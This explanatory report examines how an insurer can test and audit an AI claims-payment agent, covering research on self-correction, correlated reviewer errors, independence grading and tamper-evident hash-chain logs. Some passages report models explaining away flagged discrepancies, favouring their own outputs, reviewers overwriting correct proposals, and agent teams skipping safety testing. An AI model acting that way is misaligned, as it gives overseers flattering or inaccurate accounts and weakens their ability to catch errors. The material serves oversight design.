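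### What an auditor can test against

Critics also say that non-binding guidance gives an auditor no criterion for judging a control. Two banks could put the same agent in different tiers and both follow the OCC's framework, because nearly everything in it is something a bank "may" or "could" do. American Banker accepts that SR 11-7 suited LLMs badly but objects that the agencies removed it without a replacement for agents. Pape (2026), in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*, contrasts the agencies' decision to leave agentic AI outside their guidance with attorneys general who want Congress to do the opposite.

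One reply is that the label "non-binding" matters less than it seems. American Banker points out that the US Government Accountability Office found SR 11-7 to be a rule for the purposes of congressional review, although the agencies had issued it as guidance. Examiners can still ask a bank how it tests its agents and who challenges them. Stanley (2026) argues in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* that banks must confront the risks even without definitive guidance. Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some tools for making sure the systems operate safely. These are good reasons for a bank to have controls, but an auditor can't determine from them how good the controls must be.

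For financial reporting, auditors can find more detail in AS 2201 and COSO's guidance on generative AI. Lowenstein Sandler's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a voluntary framework for the financial sector with 230 control objectives. The framework's reference guide, which is more than 400 pages long, gives examples of evidence for audit and supervisory review, and a questionnaire matches the controls to how far a firm has adopted AI. An insurer could adopt the relevant objectives as its own policy, and an auditor could then test whether the insurer followed them.

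An auditor can use the firm's policy as a criterion for operating effectiveness, but not for design effectiveness. If the insurer's policy requires self-review of every payment under £500, the auditor can test whether each review took place. Design effectiveness depends on how many of the agent's actual errors the review catches, which the auditor can't determine from the policy. In the calculation at the start of this section, self-review was good value because it caught 40% of errors. If it caught 2%, it would save less than it cost, and the insurer would have left out the handler's reading without any benefit.

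## Can a model find errors in its own work?

In an early study, *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues tested whether models could correct their own reasoning without outside information, such as a test result or a database record. According to Song's *Cross-Context Review* (2026), the models could not, and trying sometimes made things worse.

Those models are long out of date. Later researchers have asked why self-correction fails. A model may lack the knowledge to recognise an error, or it may fail to apply knowledge it has. An insurer can reduce the second problem by changing how it asks for the review, but it can do little about the first without a different model or outside facts.

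### The self-correction blind spot

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two explanations by showing models the same error in two ways. In one version the user had made the mistake, and in the other it appeared in the model's own half-finished answer. Nothing else differed, so a model that fixed the user's error and left its own must have had the necessary knowledge. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot:

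blind spot = 1 − (share of errors fixed in its own output ÷ share fixed when the user made them)

A model's blind spot is the relative drop in its correction rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that fixes 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own therefore has a blind spot of 75%. The average across 14 open models was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error cut the blind spot by 89.3%, with no further training. Qwen3-32B, for example, went from correcting 4.5% of its own errors to 79.3%.

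Tsui traces the problem to training. People write and prefer polished answers, so models see few examples of a writer making a mistake and then catching it. Further training on 5,306 examples that included corrections cut one small model's blind spot by 76%. Hardly any of the examples were mathematical, but the model improved on mathematical tests, so it had probably learned a habit of checking rather than new facts.

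None of the 14 models was a reasoning model, meaning one trained to write out long working before it answers. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or a negative one, where they fixed their own errors slightly more often than the user's. The strongest current models do reason, so the 64.5% figure is weak evidence about an agent that an insurer would buy today.

The figure also doesn't measure how often models miss errors in production. Tsui planted the errors, and warns that the size of the gap depends on the design of the experiment. For errors that models made naturally, the method gives only a lower bound. It shows that the models knew enough to catch at least 4.3% to 10.8% of them. If the same range applied to the insurer's 200 wrong payments a month, the model would have known enough to catch at least 9 to 22 of them.

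A model with almost no blind spot can still be a poor checker. On one set of problems, a small reasoning model based on DeepSeek-R1 fixed 49.1% of the user's errors and 48.9% of its own. The two rates were nearly equal, so its blind spot was almost zero, but it left just over half of each kind of error uncorrected.

### Changing the label on a mistake

An agent's harness labels every message with a role, such as the user, a tool, or the model's own thoughts. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested whether the label alone affects what a model corrects. They put a wrong statement, such as 5 × 16 = 96, among the model's own thoughts and told the model to audit its reasoning. In other versions, they also repeated the statement verbatim as a message from the user, a calculator or a stored memory.

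The experiment covered 12 combinations of model and subject, with 30 tasks in each. In ten of them, at least one outside label significantly raised the share of cases in which the model explicitly identified the error. The best label in each of the ten added between 23 and 93 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 went from 53% to 93% on arithmetic, and Llama-3.3-70B went from 0% to 87%.

Repeating a statement draws attention to it, but this does not seem to fully explain the result, because the share rose by only seven points when Chen and colleagues repeated the error inside Qwen2.5-72B's own thoughts. Telling the same model that its earlier thoughts might contain errors lowered the share from 17% to 3%. An insurer that adds "be very careful" to the instructions may therefore not improve self-review.

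The gains come from favourable conditions. Chen and colleagues selected tasks on which the model had already failed to correct the error, and they knew which statement was wrong, which an insurer doesn't. An insurer could present each of the agent's conclusions as a colleague's note and ask for criticism, but the main experiment used only wrong statements, so it doesn't show how many correct conclusions the agent would reject. The label is also easy to override. In a related test, models almost never adopted a false statement from memory, but Qwen2.5-72B did so in 70% of cases after a one-sentence instruction to trust the memory without checking.

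Final answers did not improve significantly. The models had often silently worked out the right value and ignored their earlier mistake. A customer would get the right payment either way, but silent correction leaves no exception for staff to follow up. An explicit objection can stop a payment at a gate and gives an auditor something to inspect, so the relabelling might be more useful for control than for accuracy.

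All of these tasks had answers that the model could work out again. But a claims agent that mistakenly believes "hire or reward" covers only taxis may agree with that reading even when the harness attributes it to a colleague.

### Reviewing in a new session

A new session removes the model's earlier reasoning and also presents its earlier work as a document from outside. Song tested the effect with Claude Opus 4.6 on ten computer programs, ten technical documents and ten presentation scripts, each containing five planted errors. The model reviewed all 30 pieces three times under each of four arrangements.

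| Arrangement | What the reviewer saw | Planted errors found | Findings that matched a planted error | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One review, same session | The whole history | 28.3% | 26.2% | 27.1% |
| Second review, same session | The history and the first review | 22.7% | 21.0% | 21.7% |
| New session with the request | The original request and the work | 21.8% | 27.4% | 23.8% |
| New session, work only | The work | 27.1% | 31.5% | 28.6% |

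F1 is a score that is high only if a reviewer finds many of the errors and raises few false alarms. The review in a new session scored clearly higher than a second review in the same session. It scored 1.5 points higher than one review in the same session, a difference that could easily be chance.

Song originally reported that the new session beat all three alternatives. Song later rechecked the records, found that the broader advantage came from the first of the three runs, and excluded one same-session run because nobody could confirm that its records were unedited model output. The corrected result supports a modest recommendation that firms wanting a second review use a new session. Even that comparison is confounded by language, because the new sessions reviewed the Korean material in English and the same-session reviews were in Korean.

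For a firm considering self-review, the third column matters more than the ranking, because every arrangement missed over 70% of the planted errors. The scoring program matched findings to errors by location and shared keywords, so it may have overlooked some good findings, particularly the English ones. But none of these reviews would look dependable unless it had overlooked a great many.

The reviewers found 40% to 50% of the factual errors, such as wrong numbers, but only 13% to 20% of the omissions and 9% to 18% of the errors about whether the work would function in its intended setting. Purolea's owner also missed an omission when her AI agent left out process validation. A self-review that catches wrong numbers but misses absent requirements would have done little to help her.

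Song also used new sessions to review a draft of the paper. One found 15 errors, including numbers in the summary that contradicted the results. Another, which focused on the references, found ten that the first had missed, including seven entries with invented or incorrect author names. Neither review indicated how many errors were left.

### A checking step in a working product

Finding planted errors in short documents differs from checking regulated work. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (Dastidar, 2026) evaluates Leni, an AI business analyst in commercial use. Dastidar founded the company that sells Leni, so the overall scores warrant some caution, but he openly reports that the checking step achieved little.

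The test used 400 spreadsheet tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 edited a spreadsheet, and ordinary software recalculated every formula. A separate small model, trained as a checker, then compared the recalculated values with the task. If the checker flagged a problem, Claude tried to fix it. The experiment used recalculation and the checker together, so it doesn't show which of the two is better.

The step ran on 397 tasks, and 40 of the spreadsheets were wrong:

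| | Spreadsheet right | Spreadsheet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checker confirmed it | 357 | 32 |
| Checker flagged it | 0 | 8 |

The miss rate was 80%, and there were no false alarms. Claude repaired six of the eight flagged spreadsheets, which raised the overall score by 1.5 percentage points. The whole system scored 11 points above the model alone, but most of that gain came from better instructions and supporting software.

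Dastidar then gave the comparison back to the model that had written the spreadsheet, and the number of rescues fell from six to two. The software still recalculated the formulas, so the model had accurate values and apparently explained the discrepancies away. This is the most direct evidence against self-review in an agent that does office work, but it comes from one internal run, and a difference of four tasks could be luck. The experiment also didn't test a different large model as checker, so the small model may have done better because it was separate from the model that wrote the spreadsheet or because it was trained for exactly this job.

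Dastidar also gives a condition for when a check that triggers corrections does more good than harm:

error rate × share caught × share repaired > (1 − error rate) × false-alarm rate × share of false alarms that spoil the work

Leni's checker could only help because it raised no false alarms. Other self-reviews do raise them, and the left side of the inequality shrinks as the agent improves.

### Evidence that self-checks work

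The best case for self-review comes from *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026). Eight models wrote their reasoning as separate steps, each containing one calculation or deduction. Each model then marked its answer as right or wrong. If it marked the answer wrong, it picked out the first faulty step and tried again from the step before. The questions came from six collections covering mathematics, science and common sense.

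When the researchers told a model that its answer was wrong, it was fairly good at finding the mistake. Larger models usually went back far enough to remove the original error. With this outside help, the procedure raised accuracy on initially wrong answers by 15 to 31 percentage points, depending on the model. Models also found errors more reliably when their reasoning was divided into separate steps than when it was continuous, so a firm could gain something just by having its agent number its steps.

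Without help, the models judged their own answers correctly 70% to 87% of the time. They flagged 75.7% of wrong answers and accepted 74.9% of right ones. The procedure corrected 10.8% of the initially wrong answers and made 3.9% of the initially right ones wrong. Samanta and colleagues conclude that it does more good than harm, and that judging whether an answer is wrong remains the main limitation.

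At these rates, self-review corrects more answers than it spoils only if more than about 27% of the original answers are wrong. The insurer's agent gets 2% wrong. Of 10,000 payments, self-review would correct about 22 of the 200 wrong ones and spoil about 382 of the 9,800 right ones. The test questions were hard, and self-review would surely spoil fewer correct answers on easy claims. But at a 2% error rate, it would still add more errors than it fixed if it spoiled more than about one in 450 correct payments.

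The remedy is to let the agent flag payments but not change them. At the error-detection rates Samanta and colleagues measured, self-review would send staff 151 of the 200 wrong payments, along with about 2,460 correct ones. Checking these at ten minutes each would take about 435 hours, compared with 1,667 hours to read every payment. That is a respectable result for a sorting tool, although 49 wrong payments would go out unread.

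Repeated checking makes false alarms more common. Over more rounds, a model flagged a growing share of the wrong answers but also rejected a growing share of the right ones still under review. A harness that makes an agent keep checking until it is satisfied is therefore badly designed. Stopping after one or two rounds and referring the work to a person would avoid most of the extra false alarms.

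Training helps as well, and the blanket claim that models cannot correct themselves is out of date. Tsui's results with correction examples support this, and so does a small check by Chen and colleagues, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 explicitly corrected the planted error in every trial, whatever its label. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* compares self-correction methods on common sense, mathematics and code, and also finds that they can improve accuracy.

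The newest models may still need outside review. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks from the daily work of the research group Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Staff grade the results by the standards they apply to each other. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a later round, none of six models met the standard for an employee. Models may also be too generous to their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery et al., 2024), cited by Song, reports that models rated their own text above comparable text from other sources. Newer models may be fairer, and the amount of an insurance payment is less a matter of opinion than the quality of a text. Still, an insurer should hesitate to let its agent decide whether a handler's correction is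 an improvement.

### Improving work and controlling it

There is good evidence that self-review can improve an agent's output on average, at least where the model can work out the answer again and the review doesn't introduce many errors into correct work. The evidence that a firm can rely on self-review as a control and drop another safeguard is much weaker. Much of the disagreement about self-review comes from treating these two claims as one.

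Suppose the agent's self-review cuts wrong payments from 200 to 150 a month, and a claims handler who reads every payment catches 70% of the errors that reach her.

| Arrangement | Wrong payments sent out |
|---|---|
| Handler only | 60 |
| Self-review, then handler | 45 |
| Self-review only | 150 |

Self-review is worth having in the second row. If the insurer drops the handler because of the improvement, it sends out two and a half times as many wrong payments as before it introduced self-review, even though the review performs the same in both cases.

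A control also has to give people a reason to trust the items it passes. In Dastidar's test, 10.1% of the spreadsheets were wrong before the check, and 8.2% of the spreadsheets the checker confirmed were still wrong. The check improved the product, but a manager who saw "confirmed" next to a spreadsheet would have had little more reason to trust it. Even this result came from a separate checker that worked with recalculated values and did better than the spreadsheet's author.

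Self-correction during the work may make a later self-review less informative. A reasoning model catches many of its slips while working out the answer. The errors that remain are ones it has already missed, and they probably include a larger share of misunderstandings. If the insurer switches to such a model, the agent could make fewer errors but catch a smaller share of them in self-review. The miss rate measured on the old model would then be too low for the new one.

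Self-review may still count as a control. The studies used arithmetic, logic puzzles, planted mistakes and spreadsheets, and the miss rates varied from about 25% to 80%. An insurer that wants to use self-review on car claims has to measure the miss rate on its own claims, because it can't assume that any figure in that range applies to them.

### Measuring self-review in one deployment

The insurer should test self-review on real payments, with the errors that the agent actually makes. The review should run as it would in production, with the same model, instructions and session setup. If a fixed-rule gate checks payments before they reach the payment system, the test should include it, because self-review is needed only for errors that the gate misses.

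The insurer's handlers should then work out the right answers from the policy and the invoice without seeing the agent's amount or its review, for the same reason they should decide questions of interpretation first in ordinary work. A second handler could settle doubtful exclusions.

They must include payments that the self-review *passed*. Staff naturally look at the flagged ones, but these can only reveal false alarms. Reading all 10,000 payments would be expensive, so the insurer can check every flagged payment and a random sample of the rest. Here is an invented result:

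1. The self-review flags 300 payments, and staff find that 80 of them are wrong.
2. Staff work out 1,000 of the other 9,700 payments and find that 12 are wrong.
3. Scaling up from the sample gives about 116 wrong payments among those that passed.
4. The miss rate is 116 ÷ (116 + 80), or about 59%.
5. The false-alarm rate is 220 ÷ 9,804, or about 2%.

The estimate in the third step is based on only 12 errors, so the true miss rate could be noticeably higher or lower. The estimate is still much better evidence than a file of payments marked "verified".

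If the agent may also change its answer, the insurer needs to count the wrong payments that the review corrected and the right payments that it made wrong. Yang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, also separate keeping right answers from fixing wrong ones, because accuracy can fall after self-correction even when a model fixes some errors. A single figure for accuracy after review would not show how many payments changed in each direction. Running the same payments without the review, and then with the review in a new session, would show whether reviewing in either the same session or a new one is worth its cost.

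Finally, staff should sort the errors by cause and add up the money involved. Suppose the 59% miss rate combines a 15% rate for slips and a 95% rate for misread clauses. The insurer could then make a reasonable case for relying on self-review to catch slips in small payments, if it had decided beforehand what miss rate it would accept. It would have no case for relying on self-review to catch misread clauses, and would have to keep sending claims that depend on those clauses to a handler.

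## Does review by a second model add an independent check?

An insurer that finds its agent's self-review too weak could have a different model review the agent's work. The second model will help only with errors that it doesn't share with the first. Errors are correlated when two reviewers tend to make them on the same cases, and two models' errors can be correlated for at least three reasons.

Models from different companies learn from much of the same public text, so both may interpret driving "for hire or reward" as driving a taxi. They may also work from the same prompt. If it lists the amounts and dates to check but leaves out exclusions, neither model is likely to check for them. The models may also receive the same evidence. If the agent passes on last year's policy, the reviewer will subtract £250 just as the agent did, whichever company made it. Changing the model can help with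 errors that come from shared training text, but it won't fix a bad prompt or replace the wrong policy.

### The arithmetic of shared misses

Suppose two reviewers each miss a share q of the agent's errors. The correlation ρ (rho) between their misses is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when both reviewers miss exactly the same errors.

share that both miss = q² + ρq(1 − q)

In the claims example the agent gets 200 payments a month wrong. If each reviewer misses 20%, one reviewer alone leaves 40 errors. A second leaves 8 if ρ is 0, 24 if ρ is 0.5, and all 40 if ρ is 1. An insurer that simply multiplies the two miss rates is assuming that ρ is 0, so at a correlation of 0.5 it would send out three times as many wrong payments as it expected. (For reviewers with different miss rates, the formula becomes q₁q₂ + ρ√(q₁(1 − q₁)q₂(1 − q₂)).)

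Suppose an agent and its reviewer each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions about cover wrongly, and their errors have a correlation of 0.44. When the agent is wrong, the reviewer is also wrong about half the time. A reviewer that is 90% accurate overall may therefore catch only about half of the agent's misreadings.

### Programs that failed together

Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 independently written versions. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, as Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) recount in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) adds that a few kinds of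 fault caused most of the joint failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes joint failures to ambiguous specifications, common design strategies and similar habits of reasoning.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had theorized the year before that programmers who never speak to each other will still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder than others. In 1989 Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory to programs developed by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one method are easy for another, programs developed by the two methods can do better together than programs that fail independently.

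Suppose half of the insurer's 200 errors are slips and half are misread clauses. Check A misses 10% of the slips and 90% of the misreadings, and check B does the reverse, so each misses 100 errors on its own. Assume also that, within each kind of error, the misses of one check are unrelated to those of the other.

| Two checks | Slips both miss | Misreadings both miss | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
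| Two checks like A | 1 | 81 | 82 |
| A and B | 9 | 9 | 18 |

Independent checks with the same overall miss rate would leave 50 errors. The second check like A still removes 18 errors, and the engineer Les Hatton found that multiple versions can be worth having even if they aren't independent. But the insurer benefits far more from a second check with different weaknesses.

### Nine judges and two votes

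*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured the correlation among nine models from seven families. In the main test, each model read two sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or left it open. The majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The task is fairly close to deciding whether a policy clause covers an event.

For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors over 1,000 questions. The average goes into a formula from survey sampling:

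effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With nine judges and an average ρ of 0.391, the panel had 2.18 effective votes. In a different task, picking the better of two responses, ρ was 0.440 and the panel had 1.99 effective votes. Adding more judges can't raise the number of effective votes above 1/ρ, which is about 2.6 in the main test.

Agreement among the judges was also weak evidence that they were right. All nine gave the same answer to 319 questions, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. On two similar sets of questions, the best judge was more accurate than the panel.

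The number of "effective votes" is the number of independent judges whose average error would vary as much as the panel's. It does not measure the chance that every reviewer misses a case. In the main test, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of questions, while two independent judges with the same average error rate would both have been wrong on about 10.5%. An insurer that stops a payment whenever any one model objects could therefore catch more than "two votes" suggests. It would also get more false alarms, since at least one judge was wrong on 71% of the questions.

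Using judges from different suppliers hardly reduced the correlation between them, which was about 0.44 for pairs from the same family and 0.39 for pairs from different families. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation.

Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, but the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed. Panels of ten people had between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes, though people had an advantage because their own majority defined the right answer.

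The nine judges are well behind the models of late 2026, but better models may not be more independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

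### A different model or supplier

The best evidence for using a different model as the checker comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They had models accept or reject answers to nine sets of questions, and measured how much more accurate the accepted answers were than the original ones. Accuracy rose least when models checked their own answers, more when the checker was another model in the same family, and most when it came from a different family. Checkers accepted more wrong answers from models whose written solutions were more similar to their own.

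Part of this pattern probably arises because a strong model makes few errors, so checking its answers can't raise accuracy by much. That doesn't explain why checkers similar to the model they check accept more wrong answers, so using a different kind of model as the checker appears to have some value. Gains from checking were largest in logic and mathematics, where an answer can be easier to check than to find, and smaller for questions of factual knowledge. Deciding what an exclusion means is more like a question of factual knowledge.

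*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared auditor models from different suppliers on computer programs, some of which contained hidden defects. After eight readings, an auditor from a different supplier than the program's author had flagged 30.0% of defective programs and 16.0% of correct ones. A stronger auditor from the author's own supplier had flagged 3.6% and 3.3%. These figures count only findings the auditor graded as serious. When Dong counted every finding, the order reversed, with the same-supplier auditor flagging 59.1% of defective programs and the different-supplier auditor 34.5%. In both counts, the auditor that flagged more defective programs also raised more false alarms. The comparison therefore reflects how strict each model is at least as much as how independent it is.

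### A different method or different evidence

Dong's comparison of models with ordinary code is more useful. In one test, code traced every number in a research report to its source. The code flagged all 49 reports that contradicted their own records, but none of the 25 in which the same wrong figure appeared everywhere. A model flagged 23 of those 25, usually by working out the result independently, and its reasoning was sound in 21 cases.

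In another test, Dong planted faults in 140 tables of scientific data. Code written from the tables' documentation flagged 92, a model flagged 65, and together they flagged 112. The correlation between their misses, calculated from these counts, was only about 0.07. The model missed all the duplicated rows, which code finds easily, but it noticed that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres could not have an average radius of 1.6. The code raised no false alarms on 140 clean tables, and the model raised four.

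Dong chose the mix of faults, and a different mix would give a different correlation. Still, Littlewood and Miller's theory predicts this result, and the result supports pairing a fixed-rule gate with a model that reads the clauses.

Fewer researchers have tested giving the reviewer separate evidence, but the results are encouraging. In the airline experiment described earlier, a gate that looked up the booking caught a customer's false statement that the agent had accepted. In *Counting the Bandages*, no wrong figure reached the client when every reviewer looked up the source. The insurer's reviewer should therefore fetch the policy and invoice directly instead of receiving the agent's summary.

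### A protocol for grading independence

In September 2026, Ghanem and Al-Bander proposed that auditors grade independence instead of declaring it. Their protocol gives an audit three grades, each from 0 to 3, and uses the lowest as the overall grade.

| | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor | The agent or its operators | A second team in the same reporting line | An outside organisation that the firm pays | A third party appoints and pays the auditor |
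| What the auditor runs on | The same model and tools | A different version with shared tools | A different family, supplier and tools | No shared learned component, or code that anyone can rerun |
| What evidence it uses | The agent's own account | The provider's logs | Records that reveal later changes | Records that are also hard to fabricate at the start |

If a supplier won't disclose what its system runs on, the second grade can't exceed 1. An insurer's internal audit team that uses the same model as the agent and relies on the provider's logs would get grades of 1, 0 and 1, and an overall grade of 0. A named person, never an AI system, issues the opinion.

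Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that such a team would find and report 5.9% of the faults visible in those logs. They assumed, but did not measure, that 90% of a same-family reviewer's misses have a shared cause and that the team reports 60% of what it finds. The overall grade can also mislead. In their calculations, an internal team with a different model, code checks and well-protected records does better than an audit that scores 2 on everything, although the team's overall grade is only 1. The protocol is a good list of questions to ask about a reviewer, but its grades don't yet predict how many errors the reviewer will catch.

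Taiko Toeda reran the calculations and commented on them in October 2026. The original model rested on the assumption that some faults defeat every reviewer of the same kind, so that adding reviewers soon stops helping. Toeda showed that the correlation between pairs of reviewers can't establish this assumption. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of the insurer's 200 errors, and any two reviewers both miss about ten of the same errors. Nine reviewers would all miss about nine errors if the shared misses come from faults that defeat every reviewer, but about two if the errors merely vary in difficulty. The revised protocol incorporates this point.

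In a published response, Joel Hillier of the verification company Certisyn raised the separate problem that an unaltered record may still cover only part of what happened. Ghanem and Al-Bander now ask auditors to state what each important record covers.

### Reviewers that make things worse

The formulas so far count only the errors that reviewers miss. A reviewer who can change decisions can also make correct ones worse. In *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, Ali (2026) gave two small open models proposals to review. Each proposal had to satisfy a fixed constraint and then be the best remaining option for everyone affected. When the reviewer's recommendation took effect automatically, each model replaced 85 of 96 correct proposals with worse ones.

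Ali then applied a stricter rule to the same reviews. A change took effect only if the reviewer identified a broken constraint and code confirmed both the violation and the repair. The rule kept all 96 correct proposals, and the reviewers repaired violations just as often as before. In a second set of tasks, however, it blocked many improvements to proposals that were acceptable but not the best.

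Giving the reviewers an explicit option to keep the proposal was less dependable. In a further test with this option, one model kept all 48 correct proposals and the other replaced all 48. Stronger models may do less damage, but the insurer can avoid the risk the same way it would with self-review. It can let the second model stop a payment and cite the clause it relies on, but not change the amount.

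Adding agents can also change how carefully each one works. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The task called for catching nearly all cases while keeping costs low, which was impossible, so the agents had to choose a balance. Either one agent did the whole job or a manager agent divided it among eight others running on the same model.

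With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and close to zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Adding reviewers did not reliably close the gap, even when they were told to consider the safety of the whole system.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute most of the gap to diffusion of responsibility. Teams tested the complete program less often, noticed fewer harmful results and were less likely to fix those they noticed. Across the models, these differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a lead agent that was responsible for the whole system and could change any part of it.

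The explanation was weaker in a second task, a news recommender, and all the models were Anthropic's. Still, a claims process can have the same gap in responsibility. If the agent's instructions cover the amount and the reviewer's cover the dates, neither has to check whether the customer should be paid at all. The insurer should explicitly give one reviewer that job and the power to stop the payment.

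### Measuring what separation adds

Checking the work by a different method has the strongest measured benefit, followed by having the reviewer fetch its own evidence. Using a different model or supplier probably helps, but the size of the benefit varies with the task and is hard to separate from the effect of a stricter reviewer. Reviewing in a new session works better than reviewing a second time in the same session, but there is little evidence of any further benefit.

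An insurer could answer this question for its own claims by testing reviewers on a mix of correct and incorrect payments that staff have already worked out by hand. The reviewers would be the same model in a new session, another model from the same supplier, a model from a different supplier, and fixed-rule code. Each model would review the payments twice, once with the agent's file and once with documents fetched from the source. Changing one thing at a time would show which kind of separation helps catch errors. The insurer should also adjust the reviewers until they have about the same false alarm rate, because otherwise the strictest one will look like the most independent.

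For each wrong payment, staff record which reviewers missed it. Suppose that of 200 errors, one reviewer misses 40, another misses 50, and both miss 28. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss only 10 of the same errors. The correlation between their misses is about 0.52. Staff should repeat the calculation separately for slips and misread clauses, since a second reviewer may help with only one of them.

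To decide how large a panel should be, the insurer has to count the errors that three or more reviewers all miss and check whether that number keeps falling as it adds reviewers. Toeda's example shows that comparing reviewers in pairs isn't enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander propose a similar experiment with planted faults but have not yet run it.

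## Can the records show that a check took place?

An insurer can measure a check's miss rate on a few thousand payments. Its auditor also needs to know whether the same check ran on all the other payments that year. Inspection and reperformance, the two strongest kinds of audit test, depend on records. If the only record is the word "verified", the auditor can do little more than ask the staff what happened.

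### What a record has to contain

An audit trail is a stored record that lets an outsider reconstruct what a firm did, who or what did it, and under which version. The table shows a possible entry for the £2,400 repair claim, after the gate sent back the agent's first proposal and the agent opened the right policy.

| Field | Entry | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 18 November 2026, 10:42:07 | Put the steps in order |
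| Input | Claim form F-88213 | Confirm what the customer reported |
| Sources retrieved | Policy P-5530 as in force on 12 November; invoice I-7719 as the garage filed it | See whether the agent had the right documents |
| Model and prompt | Supplier's full version name, settings, prompt version 31 | Match the payment to a version that the insurer tested |
| Tool calls and results | Policy lookup: customer's share £500. Invoice lookup: total £2,400 | Find where a wrong value came in |
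| Proposal | Pay garage G-204 £1,900 | Compare it with the bank statement |
| Check applied | Payment gate, rule version 14: £2,400 − £500 = £1,900 | Repeat the check |
| Outcome | Pay, all checks passed | Confirm that the payment followed from the check |
| Approver | None needed up to £5,000; the head of claims approved rule version 14 | Find out who is accountable |

The insurer has to store the policy as it stood on the day, because a lookup next year might return a later version. It should also keep the earlier entry in which the gate rejected £2,150.

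If the check is a self-review, the harness should record which documents the agent opened, which values it compared and the result, with one entry per payment. An auditor can then compare the number of entries with the number of payments on the bank statement. If there are 10,000 payments and 9,940 logged reviews, 60 payments went out unchecked. This count tests whether the control operated, but it doesn't measure how many misread clauses the other reviews missed.

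Some agents also keep notes from one claim to the next. Suppose the agent wrongly noted in March that "hire or reward" covers only taxis, and has read that note before every claim since. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of trading agents, recommends recording when a belief entered an agent's memory and which later decisions used it. With such a record, an insurer that discovers the mistake can list the affected claims instead of reopening every claim since March.

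### Protecting the record from changes

The harness or the gate should write the record, and the agent should have no permission to edit it. Ren and colleagues treat any record that the agent can rewrite as the agent's own account, however detailed it is.

The insurer can also use append-only storage, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or delete old ones. US broker-dealers that keep electronic records must either use such storage or keep an audit trail that lets them recreate the original if someone alters or deletes a record.

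An administrator may still find a way around the storage settings and change the records, but a hash chain makes such changes visible. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint, and the same text always gives the same fingerprint. Each entry in the chain contains the previous entry's fingerprint, and its own fingerprint covers both that fingerprint and the entry's text.

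You can work through this toy version with pencil and paper. It covers only the amount in each entry, and the first entry uses 0 as its previous fingerprint.

fingerprint = remainder when (10 × previous fingerprint + amount in pounds) is divided by 97

| Entry | Previous fingerprint | Calculation | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent proposes £2,150 | 0 | 0 + 2,150 = 2,150 | 16 |
| 2. Gate refuses, amount due is £1,900 | 16 | 160 + 1,900 = 2,060 | 23 |
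| 3. Gate pays £1,900 | 23 | 230 + 1,900 = 2,130 | 93 |

Suppose a manager changes the first amount to £1,900 to hide the agent's mistake. Anyone who recalculates the fingerprint of entry 1 now gets 57, but the stored fingerprint is 16. If he replaces the 16 with 57, entry 1 looks fine, but entry 2 still contains 16 as its previous fingerprint. Correcting that changes the fingerprint of entry 2 to 45, and then the fingerprint of entry 3 to 22.

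Once he has rewritten all three entries, the chain is consistent again. The insurer therefore needs someone outside his control to hold a copy of the latest fingerprint. If its software sends that number to the auditor every evening, the auditor will have 93 on file and notice that the chain now ends with 22.

With the toy function, someone could easily alter an entry without changing its fingerprint. For example, changing £2,150 to £2,053 leaves the first fingerprint at 16. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which covers the whole text of an entry and has about 10^77 possible fingerprints. It is designed to make it practically impossible to find a second text with the same fingerprint.

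Even a perfect chain doesn't prove that an entry was true when the software wrote it. If the agent read £2,400 off a scanned invoice for £2,040, the chain will preserve the wrong figure. An entry that shows a claims handler approving a payment at 14:02 proves only that someone used her login, not that she opened the file.
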